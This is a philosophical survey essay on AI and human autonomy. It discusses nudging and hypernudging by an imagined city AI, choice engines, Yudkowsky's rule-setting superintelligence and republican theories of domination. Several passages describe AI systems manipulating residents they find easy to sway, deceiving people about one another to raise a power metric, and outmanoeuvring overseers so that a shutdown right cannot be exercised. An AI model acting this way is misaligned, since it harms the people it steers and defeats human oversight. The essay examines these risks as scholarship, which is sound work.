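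Many people, however, have no settled preference for a default to match. Hausman (2022) argues in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that defaults are powerful mainly because such people form their preferences on the spot. Suppose that out of 1,000 households, 200 firmly want the green tariff, 100 firmly want the old one, and 700 have no settled view. If the households with firm views act on them and the rest keep the default, 900 households end up with the green tariff when it is the default, but only 200 do when the old tariff is.

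If surveyed a year later, the 700 might say they were satisfied whether the council had introduced the green default or kept the old one, since people tend to rationalise what they have. This is a problem for Thaler and Sunstein's aim of making people better off as judged by themselves, because the nudge may have produced that judgement.

Hausman's solution is to rely on rough generalisations, such as that better health is good for most people. He thinks these justify a weak influence that anyone can ignore. But the main case for the green tariff is that it benefits other people, so the council would need to argue that the tariff shares the burden fairly.

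Defenders of nudging also point out that context always affects how people reason, and that inertia would affect residents under any default. Schmidt and Engelen add that sticking with defaults can be rational. Someone with little time can sensibly keep the default tariff if she can rely on whoever set it to look after her interests.

This seems to be the best answer to Hausman and Welch, because it treats what they call a flaw as a reasonable policy. But whether the policy is reasonable depends on the environment. When everyone has the same default, residents who read their bills give some protection to those who don't, because they will complain if the default is a bad deal. Under the personalised default, the attentive residents get good terms and have nothing to complain about. The neighbour now pays $15 because he trusts defaults, a habit that used to save him time.

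### What AI adds

Hausman came to think that nudges were probably too weak to threaten autonomy seriously. In 2018 he cited a trial in which electronic reminders, financial incentives and social support failed to get heart-attack patients to take their medicine, though he acknowledged that one trial does not prove much. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* cites an analysis that found no evidence that nudging works after correcting for publication bias. But Mills and Sætra (2022), in *The autonomous choice architect*, cite a study of organ donation in which opt-out defaults led to donor rates of around 98 to 99 per cent in several European countries. If most nudges are weak and a few are very strong, Hausman's view is less reassuring when applied to a system that can find the strong ones.

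Mills and Sætra argue that AI is well suited to this search because designing a choice is basically a matter of selecting an option to promote and a technique for promoting it. With three tariffs and four techniques, such as a default or a comparison with other households, the city has twelve combinations. A human team might test a few and use the best one for everybody. An AI could select a combination for each of 100,000 households and reconsider whenever it got new data. Mills and Sætra report that years ago Facebook's algorithm was already picking about 300 posts a day for each user out of roughly 1,500, which no human team could do in the time the app takes to load.

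They judge a design mainly by what they call its potency, the proportion of people who choose the option the architect wants. They acknowledge that under strict nudge theory, the test would be whether people were better off by their own judgment. The two measures can conflict. An AI that maximises potency has a reason to learn which residents are easiest to sway, whether or not swaying them does them any good.

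Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, uses the term "hypernudge" for steering in which a system uses data about people to continuously adjust the choices each person is offered. A paper pension form stays the same when an employee opts out, but the city's AI would use each refusal as data. If the neighbour finally noticed the $15 tariff and opted out, the AI could try $12, or wait until a month when he was busy. He could still opt out with a click each time. Thaler and Sunstein see opting out as protection against the planner's mistakes, but here it would also help the planner steer people more effectively.

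Some philosophers, including Andreas Matthias, have argued that people cannot bear full responsibility for what complex machines do. Mills and Sætra disagree, because people still design, implement and control these systems. In 2022 they assumed that humans would keep inventing the techniques and AI would choose among them. That assumption now looks dated, since ChatGPT readily gave Sunstein sales tactics in 2024, but their conclusion about responsibility does not depend on it. The council may never have approved a rule that charged people more for ignoring their post, but it told the AI to maximise acceptance and could have ruled out such methods.

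The philosopher Philipp Koralus argues in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that personalisation also makes steering harder to challenge. People can discuss and object to a warning label on sugary drinks when everyone sees it, but if only some people do, they lack the shared experience that a public argument needs. A general notice that an AI "may contain nudges in the public interest" would be about as useful as a cookie banner. Koralus asks who would buy a personal AI that showed them gruesome warnings they disliked, and concludes that personalised versions of many existing nudges make sense only if someone other than the user has significant control over the AI.

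### The objection to a system that works

Sunstein's choice engine, which tailors advice to each person, could be open, accurate and welcome to its users. It would then be hard to call manipulative on any of the accounts above. Brendan McCord argues in the Cosmos Institute essay that it would still erode self-rule, and that it would do so because it worked well. McCord distinguishes agency, the ability to get what one wants, from autonomy, which requires a person to set the standards by which she judges her options. An engine could find a resident a cheaper and cleaner tariff than she would have found herself. But if it also decided how much money cutting a ton of carbon was worth to her, she would have more agency and less autonomy.

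McCord also thinks Sunstein misreads Hayek, who was concerned with more than gathering scattered knowledge. People produce much of that knowledge by making choices, living with the consequences and adjusting, so an engine that chose for them could prevent some of it from being produced. Koralus makes a similar point about pensions. For much of the twentieth century, many employees could rely on a final-salary pension and had little to decide, so they had little practice in planning for themselves when pensions changed. A new default might solve that problem today but leave people equally unprepared for the next change.

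McCord expects the damage to be unequal. People with strong habits of deliberation would use choice engines as tools, while others would hand over their judgement, perhaps without realising it. McCord cites a 2025 study in which experienced programmers were 19 per cent slower with AI assistants but believed they were faster. The study is only indirect evidence that people misjudge how an assistant affects them, because it measured speed rather than autonomy and coding tools have improved a great deal since then.

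McCord's objection is weaker when a resident states her own standard, for example by asking for the greenest tariff under $90 a month, than when an engine infers it from her behaviour.

### An AI that asks questions

Koralus accepts that people will need help from AI because they face more decisions than they can handle. Those who refuse help may become ineffective, but those who accept constant steering may stop governing themselves. He proposes an AI that works like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student knows the main views on a subject and has faced its central questions. The teaching can succeed even if the student ends up disagreeing with the tutor.

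The theory behind this uses the idea of "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for questioning. A person's judgement is in equilibrium if she would still hold it whichever of the relevant questions she went on to consider. Koralus thinks that a question from someone else can change her mind and still leave the new view fully her own, as long as it helps her towards a judgement in equilibrium.

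In the city, such an AI might ask a resident how much extra she would pay for cleaner electricity, and whether anyone at home depends on electric heating. She might at first favour the green tariff, then change her mind after the second question. The new judgement would be hers, because she reached it by considering something that mattered to her.

Nobody has time to consider every question, and Koralus thinks it is enough to respond to questions when they arise. He also thinks good surroundings can make quick decisions reliable. Someone who has stocked her fridge carefully can eat what she finds there and would probably stand by the choice after reflection. That is less likely if the fridge is full of cake and champagne. The same test could apply to defaults. A tariff would pass if residents would keep it after considering the relevant questions, even if most of them never do. The 700 undecided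 households are harder to assess, because their answers might depend on which question came first.

Koralus acknowledges that questions can also steer people. In his example, a hurried customer is about to order fish and vegetables from a delivery service when he notices a sign with a question about whether he has seen what is most popular in his area. He worries about missing out and orders something else, for a reason he would reject if he stopped to think. The sign contains no false statement and removes none of his options.

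The city's AI could do the same thing. It could ask a resident whether she would pay $6 a month for cleaner air for local children, or whether she would pay $72 a year more for the same electricity. Both questions could accurately describe the same tariff, but they would probably get different answers. Asking both would help, but the AI would still choose the order and when to stop asking.

Koralus answers that the questioner must be seeking the truth and trying to help the other person reach a stable judgement. Hausman and Welch similarly see a large difference between trying to give people reasons and trying to exploit their inattention, even though a speaker's smile may do more to convince people than the argument does. But an AI's aims are hard to check from the questions it asks, since a manipulative system could ask many of the same ones. Koralus cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations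 with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories as an early sign that his goal is realistic. However, a skilful manipulator might also be able to change people's minds for some time.

Koralus's proposal therefore also depends on who controls the AI. He wants users to own their systems, keep their deliberations private, decide which communities' questions the system draws on, and have competing systems to choose from. The city's AI fails most of these conditions because residents cannot replace it. A resident might be better off with her own assistant that could question the city's default for her.

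## The view that an AI may set general rules but not steer individual lives

A resident with her own assistant would still get help with one decision after another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning that a badly designed superintelligence could kill everyone, thinks even a well-designed one should be wary of giving that kind of help. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), an essay in a series on what would make life worth living in a very good future, he suggests that a friendly superintelligence could improve the rules of the world people live in and otherwise leave them alone.

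### The analogy with legal precedent

Yudkowsky got the idea from stare decisis, the doctrine that courts should follow earlier courts' decisions. The standard rationale is that people can sign contracts and make plans only if they know how the law will treat them. On this account, judges provide a predictable environment in which people can improve their own lives, and don't have to bring about the best possible result in every case. Before he learned this rationale, Yudkowsky took the doctrine for mere respect for the past, which made no sense to him because later judges know more and no engineer treats an earlier engineer's design as binding.

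Yudkowsky uses "optimising" to mean steering the future towards outcomes one prefers. Someone who lives by her own strength does this for herself, imperfectly, with some understanding of how her actions affect what happens. A helper steers her future in roughly the same direction. Human helpers leave her plenty to do, because they cannot predict or control very much. But a superintelligence's help could be so strong that good outcomes no longer depended on her choices, or she could come to think it so reliable that she stopped trying. Yudkowsky compares this loss of effort to what happens to some heirs with hundred-million-dollar trust funds.

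An AI could keep people trying by pretending that its help is unreliable. Yudkowsky rejects this, because people want to steer their own lives and not just believe that they do. McCord's worry about lost practice applies here too. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) describes how the loss could build up, because people come to each new system with skills that earlier systems have partly shaped.

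### The AI that adds $250

In Yudkowsky's main example, an AI forecasts that a woman will earn $999,750. It gives her $250 so that she will have at least $1,000,000, then leaves. She earns the rest, as she would have anyway.

If she had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen that and given her the whole million, even though it is natural to say that she made 99.975 per cent of the money herself. If she earns some amount e below the target, the AI pays her $1,000,000 − e, so her total is always $1,000,000. If the AI instead gave her a flat $1,000,000 whatever she earned, her total would be e + $1,000,000.

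| She earns | Total with a top-up to $1,000,000 | Total with a flat gift of $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

An extra dollar of earnings adds a dollar to her total under the flat gift, but adds nothing under the top-up policy until she passes the target. The flat gift, though larger, therefore leaves the outcome more dependent on her effort. Its size doesn't matter here, since a flat gift of $250 would also let her keep every extra dollar.

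People who design welfare systems face the same choice. A benefit that guarantees everyone a minimum income and shrinks by a dollar for each dollar earned works like the top-up, while an unconditional income works like the flat gift. One reader of the essay wanted fixed benefit rules for a related reason, to keep officials from deciding how much help would be good for each person.

The flat gift keeps the link between effort and outcome, but it might still weaken her motivation, because someone who already has a million dollars has less reason to work for another. It therefore avoids only one of Yudkowsky's two dangers.

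The top-up could also be a general rule that the AI publishes, applies to everyone and never changes. People would understand it easily, but for anyone below the target, effort would still make no difference to the total. A rule can therefore be general and predictable and still deprive people of control over an outcome.

### Does the AI's reasoning matter, or only its act?

The essay presents the disagreement as a dialogue. One side points out that the woman's future depends on what she does, because if she stops working after the AI has handed over $250 and left, she will have only $250.

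The other side appeals to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a very accurate predictor who offers someone two boxes. An open box contains $1,000. A closed box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Some people would take only the closed box, reasoning that the predictor will have foreseen this choice and put the million inside. By the same reasoning, if the woman decided to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen it and given her $1,000,000, so her total would be the same either way.

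The first side finds this alarming. If an AI could only ever give $250, or settled on $250 without predicting the woman's earnings in detail, she would get the same money and live the same life, but the second side would no longer object. The second side would object again if an AI gave her a flat million dollars because it wanted her to end up with exactly $1,999,750. It is hard to help someone whose preferences depend on the exact reasoning behind the help, especially if she claims to care only about what works.

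The second side answers that people sometimes care about more than results. Someone trying to make her own way in life has good reason to mind if another does it for her, even though someone trying to cure cancer shouldn't mind who cures it. The AI's reasoning also affects what it does, since it would hardly have given her exactly $250 if it hadn't been aiming at a round million.

A comment on the essay offers a better way to put the second side's point. One can ask what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less, and whether the outcomes would have differed in proportion to her effort, rather than how the AI reasoned. If the AI that wants her to have exactly $1,999,750 would have given her $100,000 more had it expected her to earn $100,000 less, it was making up the difference. If it would have given her the same million anyway, the result was still up to her, even though the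 AI knew what it would be.

Foreseeing someone's response does not by itself undermine her autonomy. A friend can know that she will order the fish without interfering with her choice, but a restaurant that keeps changing the menu until she orders it undermines her autonomy. She cannot observe whether the AI would have changed the amount if it had foreseen a different response, because the $250 she sees is consistent with either policy. She would need to know the AI's policy in advance and have reason to believe that the AI follows it.

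Another comment defends the first side, arguing that even under the top-up she still chooses between a life of work and one of idleness, though she ends up with the same amount of money either way. If she wanted to build a business and cared little about the money, the AI has left her most of what matters to her.

### Measuring people's power over outcomes

Heitzig and Potham (2026) make this disagreement more precise in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They propose that an AI should try to increase people's power, measured by how many different goals a person could attain and how reliably. For each possible goal, the AI estimates the probability that the person would attain it if it were her goal, with a discount for delay. It squares these figures, which gives more weight to goals she can attain reliably, and adds them up. Her power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm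 of the sum. If she can attain any one of k goals for certain and without delay, she has log₂ k bits of power.

Suppose the woman in Yudkowsky's example can choose to earn $0, $250,000, $500,000 or $750,000, and her possible goals are final totals. With the flat gift she can reach four totals, which gives her 2 bits of power. With the top-up she can reach only one, so she has 0 bits. But if her possible goals also include how she gets the money, such as by building a business, her four choices lead to four different lives and she has 2 bits under either policy. The two sides of Yudkowsky's dialogue could therefore accept the same measure and still disagree about which goals to count.

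Heitzig and Potham's AI would limit the number of options it gives people, because people choose less accurately from long menus. Suppose someone picks the option she wants 88 per cent of the time from a menu of two, 60 per cent from six and 28 per cent from twenty. Squaring this probability for each option on a menu and adding the results gives about 1.5 for two options, 2.2 for six and 1.6 for twenty, so an AI that maximised her power would offer her about six.

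The AI would also tend to commit in advance to how it will respond, since this helps people plan. In an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham have the AI assume that people prepare for the worst action it has not ruled out. When it credibly rules out a harmful action, more of their plans become worth attempting. This gives the AI a reason to follow known rules even if nobody has told it that rules are valuable.

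Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI might give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would make them less able to reach their goals. For example, if residents would cooperate only because they wrongly expected their neighbours to, the AI might encourage that mistake. A person can therefore gain power, as Heitzig and Potham measure it, while the AI deceives her.

Helping people one at a time creates a further problem, because help for one person can reduce another's control. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They put a user, a bystander and an AI assistant in small grid worlds with walls and movable boxes, and trained the assistant to increase the user's influence over what happened next. Depending on the set-up, the bystander lost influence in 27 to 96 per cent of the worlds. Actions that would have led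 the bystander to different places could then all end in the same one, much as different earnings all lead to $1,000,000 under the top-up. The bystanders were simple programs, so we can infer little from these percentages about how often real assistants would do this to people. The simulations do show that an assistant can harm a third party's control without aiming to, and that an AI serving each resident separately might need common rules to keep its help for one from blocking another.

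### Rules and commands

Yudkowsky's own proposal is that a superintelligence could give people a world with improved rules, stable and simple enough for them to use for their own purposes. He compares such rules to gravity. People pray to anything that resembles a god, but they don't pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes. They know that gravity won't adapt to anybody's needs, so they learn how it works and build aeroplanes that fly. He offers this as a minimum standard for other proposals to beat.

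Hayek (1944) had already made much of this argument in *The Road to Serfdom*. He distinguished rules that a government announces beforehand, which he compared to signposts, from orders that it issues as it goes along, which he compared to telling people which road to take. He argued that people can use their knowledge of their own circumstances only if they can predict what the state will do, so more state planning makes it harder for individuals to plan.

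In the invented city, if the AI sets the same congestion charge for every driver and announces it a year ahead, the charge is like a signpost, because someone looking for a job can work out what the commute would cost. If the AI recalculated the charge every ten minutes, it would still treat all drivers alike, but nobody could plan around it. The personalised default is even further from Hayek's ideal, because it depends on a prediction about one household, and under Yeung's hypernudging it would change whenever the household reacted.

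The philosopher Brian Kogelmann thinks planning cannot be the whole reason to value such rules. In *Planning, Market Dynamism, and the Rule of Law* (2026), he argues that markets ruin plans too. Cars put carriage drivers out of work without any change in the law. If protecting plans were the aim, Hayek should have wanted to restrain markets as well. Kogelmann proposes valuing the rules instead because they support Mill's ideal of a life in which people exercise their creative powers, which free markets can also support. That may justify Hayek's support for both, but rules that are general, stable and easy to understand still do not guarantee anyone an adequate range of options, and Wall's family farmer could lose his farm under them.

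### A rule-setter with foresight

Hayek thought that lawmakers could be impartial only because they didn't know whom their laws would help. Once they can foresee a law's effects on particular people, he argued, they are choosing between those people's ends, and the law becomes a tool for the lawmakers' own purposes. If everything were foreseeable, "the state could hardly do anything and remain impartial". A superintelligence would foresee much more than any legislature can. It could compare thousands of possible congestion charges, each applying equally to everyone, and choose the one that would make a particular shopkeeper move away.

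This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's proposal, but a simple rule limits what even a perfect forecaster can do. Suppose the AI wants people to have $1,000,000 each on average, and has to give everyone the same amount. If two people will earn $400,000 and $800,000, it gives each of them $400,000, leaving them with $800,000 and $1,200,000. If the poorer one were going to earn $100,000 more, the AI would foresee it and cut each gift to $350,000, leaving her with $850,000. She would keep half of her extra earnings. If the AI could instead top up each person to $1,000,000 individually, she would keep none. With n people sharing equally sized gifts, she would keep 1 − 1/n of her extra earnings, or 99.999 per cent in a city of 100,000.

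The AI has little control here over how any one person fares because it can adjust only one number. If the charge varied by street, hour, type of vehicle and occupation, the AI could write a clause that in practice applied to only one household. Rules that are general in form therefore protect people from a far-sighted rule-setter only if they are also fairly simple.

One could also limit what the AI knows. Heitzig and Potham's AI has a general model of how people with various goals behave, but does not try to find out which goals any particular person has. This is close to building in the ignorance that Hayek valued. But such ignorance can lead to avoidable harm. Suppose two versions of the charge would clean the air equally well, but one would bankrupt a baker. A well-disposed AI that could foresee this would surely choose the other. Hayek left some room for such cases, since he accepted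 building regulations with known short-term effects on particular people as long as those effects were not the main reason for the rule. The AI could similarly check its rules for serious harm to individuals without using them to decide how each person's life should go.

### Can people understand the rules?

People can easily plan around gravity, but a good rule about pollution or medical care might need so many conditions that only a superintelligence could apply it. One of Yudkowsky's readers worried that people would then be living under an alien mind, even if a fairly friendly one. People might find it easier to predict something that behaved like a person.

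Yudkowsky replied that the rules have to be understandable even if the process that produced them is not. An AI that understood people could treat this as a requirement and give up some precision to meet it. He thinks modern law already fails badly at this, since nobody can know all the regulations, and he suggested that one person should be able to read all of the law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night. That limit is still generous, since someone reading 250 words a minute for the other sixteen hours of each day would get through about seven million words.

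Simple wording can also make a rule less predictable. Another reader pointed out that a law in plain language will be ambiguous in hard cases, and someone then has to interpret it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law*, Hayek himself came to doubt in the 1970s that precise written rules make judges more predictable, and preferred principles that develop gradually through many court decisions. The eighteenth-century philosopher Montesquieu thought that despots tend to have simple laws and that complicated laws help protect people from power. Residents could perhaps cope with complicated rules if each had an AI assistant to explain how the rules applied to them, but they would then rely on AI to understand the rules as well as to make them.

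### Harsh rules and unusual cases

Clear, general rules can still be terrible. Kogelmann notes that a law allowing officials to torture convicted criminals would meet Hayek's formal requirements if it were public, clear, stable and equally applied. Hayek accepted that a law could meet these requirements and still be harmful. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller hoped that rulers would hesitate to write cruelty into general, public laws, but he admitted that the connection was tentative. Slavery in the United States and apartheid in South Africa both had extensive legal codes.

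Those codes treated racial groups differently, so they would fail Hayek's requirement of equality. A ban on all public worship would pass it, even though the ban would matter far more to believers than to atheists. Equality is also a weaker safeguard when an AI makes the rules, because the AI doesn't have to live under them. Legislators who vote for a congestion charge, by contrast, may have to pay it themselves.

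Even a reasonable rule will fit some people badly. A nurse who drives home at three in the morning, when no trams are running, pays the same charge as a commuter who could have taken a tram. Hayek accepted that equal rules produce unequal results, because producing the same result for different people requires treating them differently. Aristotle thought a few cases were too difficult for general rules and needed a judge's insight, but he wanted to keep such cases to a minimum.

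The AI could exempt all night workers, which would still be a general rule. Each exemption makes the rules fairer to someone, but it also makes them harder to understand and gives the AI another way to target individuals. It might be better to keep the charge simple and let a human tribunal hear appeals from people like the nurse. This would make outcomes somewhat less predictable, but only in unusual cases, and the tribunal would not set rules for the whole city.

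### Who decides which rules are better?

Yudkowsky did not think designers should build his preference for general rules into an AI. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he imagines a superintelligence that sets up better rules, fades into the background and disappears once nobody needs it. But he says programmers have no right to impose their philosophies, his included, on everyone else.

His alternative, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), proposed that the AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, to the extent that those wishes agreed. The AI would need more agreement to steer humanity into a narrow future than to rule one out, and it would leave options open where it could not yet predict people's decisions. This favours broad rules over detailed steering, but the AI might still run people's finances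 if nearly everyone, on reflection, would want it to.

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that such a procedure would still be its designers' choice, no matter how many other people's wishes it took into account. People who had never agreed to it might see the attempt to put them under the AI's control as an act of war. Only the AI's own restraint would keep its rules from changing.

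## The view that unchecked power takes freedom away even when used kindly

Republican political theorists think that people who depend on an AI's restraint in this way are already unfree, even if the AI never changes a rule. The name refers to the Roman republic, not a modern party. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, explains that the Romans used the word *dominatio* for a slave's dependence on a master's will. A kind master might let a slave live much as he pleased, but only for as long as the master was willing, so the slave was still not free.

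Pettit's modern example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics. At election time, the employer lets her say what she likes, but she is still speaking by permission, even if she never asks for it.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin made two other ideas of freedom famous. *Digital Domination* (2025) describes negative liberty as the absence of restraints, and positive liberty as being one's own master, especially by bringing one's desires under rational control. The worker could have both and still lack republican freedom. Independence is the component of autonomy closest to republican freedom.

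### Interference and domination

Pettit counts four things as interfering with a person's choice: removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do one of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates the first three with a bicycle. Running over the bicycle removes the owner's option of riding it. Slashing a tyre replaces that option with the worse one of riding it after a repair. Telling a gullible owner that only idiots ride bicycles misrepresents the option. For Pettit, replacing an option includes making it more burdensome, and misrepresenting one includes manipulation as well as lying.

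To dominate someone is to have the power to interfere in her choices more or less at will. A kind master therefore dominates even if he never interferes. Some interference, however, involves no domination. A man who drinks too much might give a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and tell her to return it only at a day's notice. If he asks for it tonight and she refuses, she interferes by removing an option, but she doesn't dominate him, because she is following his instructions and he can end the arrangement tomorrow. Republicans think that laws can likewise interfere without dominating if citizens share control over them.

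Republican theorists traditionally call uncontrolled power "arbitrary". Pettit uses the word to mean "unchecked", so power can be arbitrary even if an agent uses it for excellent reasons.

Pettit is mainly concerned with what he calls basic liberties, the choices that matter most for living well in a particular society, such as managing one's own affairs, associating with others and moving house. People need equal protection in these choices, and enough of it to pass the "eyeball test". A person passes if she can look others in the eye without good reason to fear them or defer to them because of their power to interfere. The test concerns her reasons, not her feelings, so a timid person may pass it, and a slave who stares defiantly at his master still fails. She doesn't need complete protection, because some penalties are trivial and the prospect of being shunned may be enough to restrain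 a rich neighbour.

### The city's five measures

On Pettit's definition, the five things that the invented city's AI did could be classified like this:

| Measure | Effect on residents' options | Kind of interference |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Green default | Keeping the old tariff takes a minute's effort | Trivial replacement, or none |
| (b) Congestion charge | Driving into the centre costs money | Replacement |
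| (c) Street closures | Nobody can drive along certain streets | Removal |
| (d) New tram | Residents gain a way to travel | None |
| (e) Personalised default | Doing nothing costs some households more than others | Replacement, and misrepresentation if the AI relies on false assumptions |

The green default is the hardest to classify. Pettit treats two versions of an option as the same if the person choosing does not care about the difference, such as writing to a newspaper by letter or by email. A resident who doesn't mind filling in a form therefore still has her old option. But her neighbour, who never opens his post, can no longer do nothing and pay the old price. So a default may interfere most with the people it is most likely to influence. Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, count only the removal of an option as interference. On their view, only the street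 closures would clearly interfere.

The tram interferes with nobody, but it could give the AI more power. A resident might sell her car because the tram is so good. The AI could then strand her by cancelling the service, which it could not do while she had a car. The tram might also put a bus route out of business. Pettit discusses a similar case, in which a new technology makes people's skills redundant. He thinks they have a complaint against the state if it fails to help, even though no one intended the original loss or is to blame for it. The bus passengers could make the same complaint against the council.

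The table shows where the AI interferes, but whether it dominates anyone depends on who controls it. Pettit distinguishes three powers that make a state dominating. Corralling power lets it force people to stay within its borders. Discriminatory power lets it treat individuals as it likes, without having to treat similar cases alike. Discretionary power lets it impose whatever general laws it prefers.

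Residents can move away from the city, so the AI has no corralling power over them. The personalised default depends on discriminatory power, which the council could remove by requiring the AI to offer similar households the same terms. Yudkowsky's general rules would also remove most of that power. But a superintelligence that could choose any general rules would still have discretionary power over everyone, and people might have nowhere else to go.

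Pettit's remedy for discretionary power is popular control. Citizens choose who governs, and individuals can challenge decisions in the courts, in the media or on the streets. He thinks this control is adequate if people who dislike a decision, such as one to build a prison near their homes, have good reason to see it as just tough luck rather than a sign that the authorities were hostile or indifferent to them. By this test, a café owner whose street the AI closed would need good reason to believe that the same procedure could have closed any other street, and that she had as much say in it as other residents.

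Sunstein relies on an easy opt-out to protect freedom of choice, but on this view residents would have the opt-out only by permission if the AI could abolish it at will. They might be freer under a congestion charge that they controlled, even though it interferes with them, than under an AI that they did not control and that had only ever given them a tram.

### Sparrow's argument about friendly superintelligence

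In 1970, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if people were lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to explain why even this lucky outcome would be bad. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. An agent dominates people if it can interfere in their choices and nothing forces it to respect their interests as they themselves see them.
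2. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices.
3. Nothing would force it to respect their interests, because it could outwit any attempt to limit its power or overthrow it.
4. It would therefore dominate them, even if it was friendly and never interfered.
5. People whom another agent dominates are unfree, so a concern for freedom gives humanity strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

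The claim that people could not overthrow the AI matters most. Sparrow says that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", meaning that a government has to justify itself in terms that citizens accept and lose power if it fails to convince them. A friendly superintelligence might justify itself very well. It could ask everyone what they wanted, listen to their deliberations and carry out the result. But people could not make it stop if they rejected its justification.

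Some researchers hope to build an AI that would never want to harm people. Sparrow admits that such an AI would test the limits of republican intuitions, but thinks people would still be subject to its will, because it could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if the AI could not act against them, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could limit a superintelligence in this way, and wonders whether it would still be an agent if they did. Permanently fixing its motives would also be dangerous if it was mistaken about people's interests.

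In his earlier work, Pettit gave internal limits slightly more weight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held in 2012 that self-restraint reduces domination only if it disables the agent, as a deep-seated neurosis might. On that view, whether training can reduce an AI's domination of people depends largely on whether it can make the AI unable to interfere, or only unwilling.

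Sparrow also expects a superintelligence to change how people behave. People might try to please the AI in case it turned against them, just as dogs and cats try to please their owners to get fed. They would find it harder to make plans if they were always wondering how it would react. Such deference and worry would be a sign that they failed the eyeball test, although Pettit thinks they would fail it even if they felt relaxed.

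*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) strengthens the claim that people could not control a superintelligence. Central banks know more about monetary policy than most legislators do, but legislators can still change a bank's mandate. When an institution dominates people, the usual republican remedy is to reform it, for example by replacing its officials or narrowing its powers. But if the domination comes from the difference in ability between people and the AI, no reform of the institution will remove it. People could keep a legal right to switch the AI off and still be unable to exercise that right if the AI could outmanoeuvre them.

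Rost adds that Pettit's theory assumes people can understand those in power well enough to challenge them. But people may be able to challenge some decisions without that understanding. The café owner does not need to understand the AI's traffic model to know that she has lost half her customers, and other residents can judge whether her complaint is reasonable. They would have much more trouble challenging the claim that any other arrangement would have been worse. Rost thinks the difference in ability between people and the AI becomes critical when human overseers can no longer evaluate the AI independently, and that republican theory would need new ideas to deal with this.

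Sparrow accepts that people might sometimes have reason to become an AI's pets, but thinks the benefits would need to be spectacular to justify giving up their freedom.

### Would a good God make people unfree?

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies that Sparrow's reasoning would also give people a reason to hope that God does not exist. Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne argues that such a God must be perfectly good, because God would always know which action was best and no irrational desire would prevent God from taking it.

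This God could interfere in any human choice. If a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, God's goodness does not solve the problem. Nobody could overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. Even a God who never intervened would dominate everyone, because God would still be able to intervene.

Luck also uses the comparison to answer Sparrow's doubt about agency. A perfectly good God could not want to do anything immoral, yet people usually still think of God as an agent. Most humans are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. So an AI that could not want to harm people might be an agent as well.

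A committed republican could accept the conclusion about God, and people who already hope that God does not exist will not be troubled by it. Luck therefore also argues directly that people should not want complete freedom. In one imagined future, humanity has a friendly superintelligence that cannot act against human interests. People become decadent, start to fear that other civilisations will threaten their luxury, and destroy or dominate all other sentient life. The second future is the same, except that the AI can act against human interests when appropriate, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates humanity in it.

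Luck concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as possible while leaving room for a dominator that interferes only when it is right to do so. Luck also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents must dominate their children to some extent, because eliminating parental power would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. Luck acknowledges that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not, and does not argue that humanity is too immature to govern itself.

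The two futures show that freedom is not the only thing that matters. But both involve domination, since humanity dominates or destroys everyone else if the AI does not intervene. A republican who cared about all sentient beings could therefore support stopping the attack. The example also leaves out an AI that people had bound in advance only to prevent atrocities. That AI would interfere with them, but they would have had some control over its mandate. Parental power is also limited, since parents lose most of it as their children grow up, and courts can remove a child from abusive parents before then.

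Luck finds some support in Pettit's own work. In 1997, after describing how an ideal republic would work, Pettit worried that ordinary people might be unable to sustain it and that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could. Luck takes this to suggest that Pettit may have seen machines as promising rulers for a free state, but admits that the remark may only be rhetorical. The remark also fits a reading in which incorruptible machines serve as officials of Pettit's republic, subject to its elections, courts and division of powers. Sparrow objects to a machine that nobody can check, even if it is incorruptible.

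In *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) call Luck's approach highly problematic if people understand how the superintelligence works, and even more so if they don't. Luck says that a benevolent dominator might be acceptable but expresses little confidence that a friendly superintelligence would be one.

### Does this make everyone a dominator?

If the mere ability to interfere takes freedom away, it is hard to see how anyone could be free. A large, gentle man could overpower most of his neighbours, a gifted talker could persuade gullible people to hand over their savings, and a nurse could infect a patient's wound instead of cleaning it. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman therefore suggests that people dominate others only when they actually interfere or try to.

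Groups make the problem worse. Keith Dowding points out that whatever a person might do, some combination of other people could stop her. Niko Kolodny, one of Pettit's main critics, argues that if a merely possible group can dominate someone, domination is inescapable.

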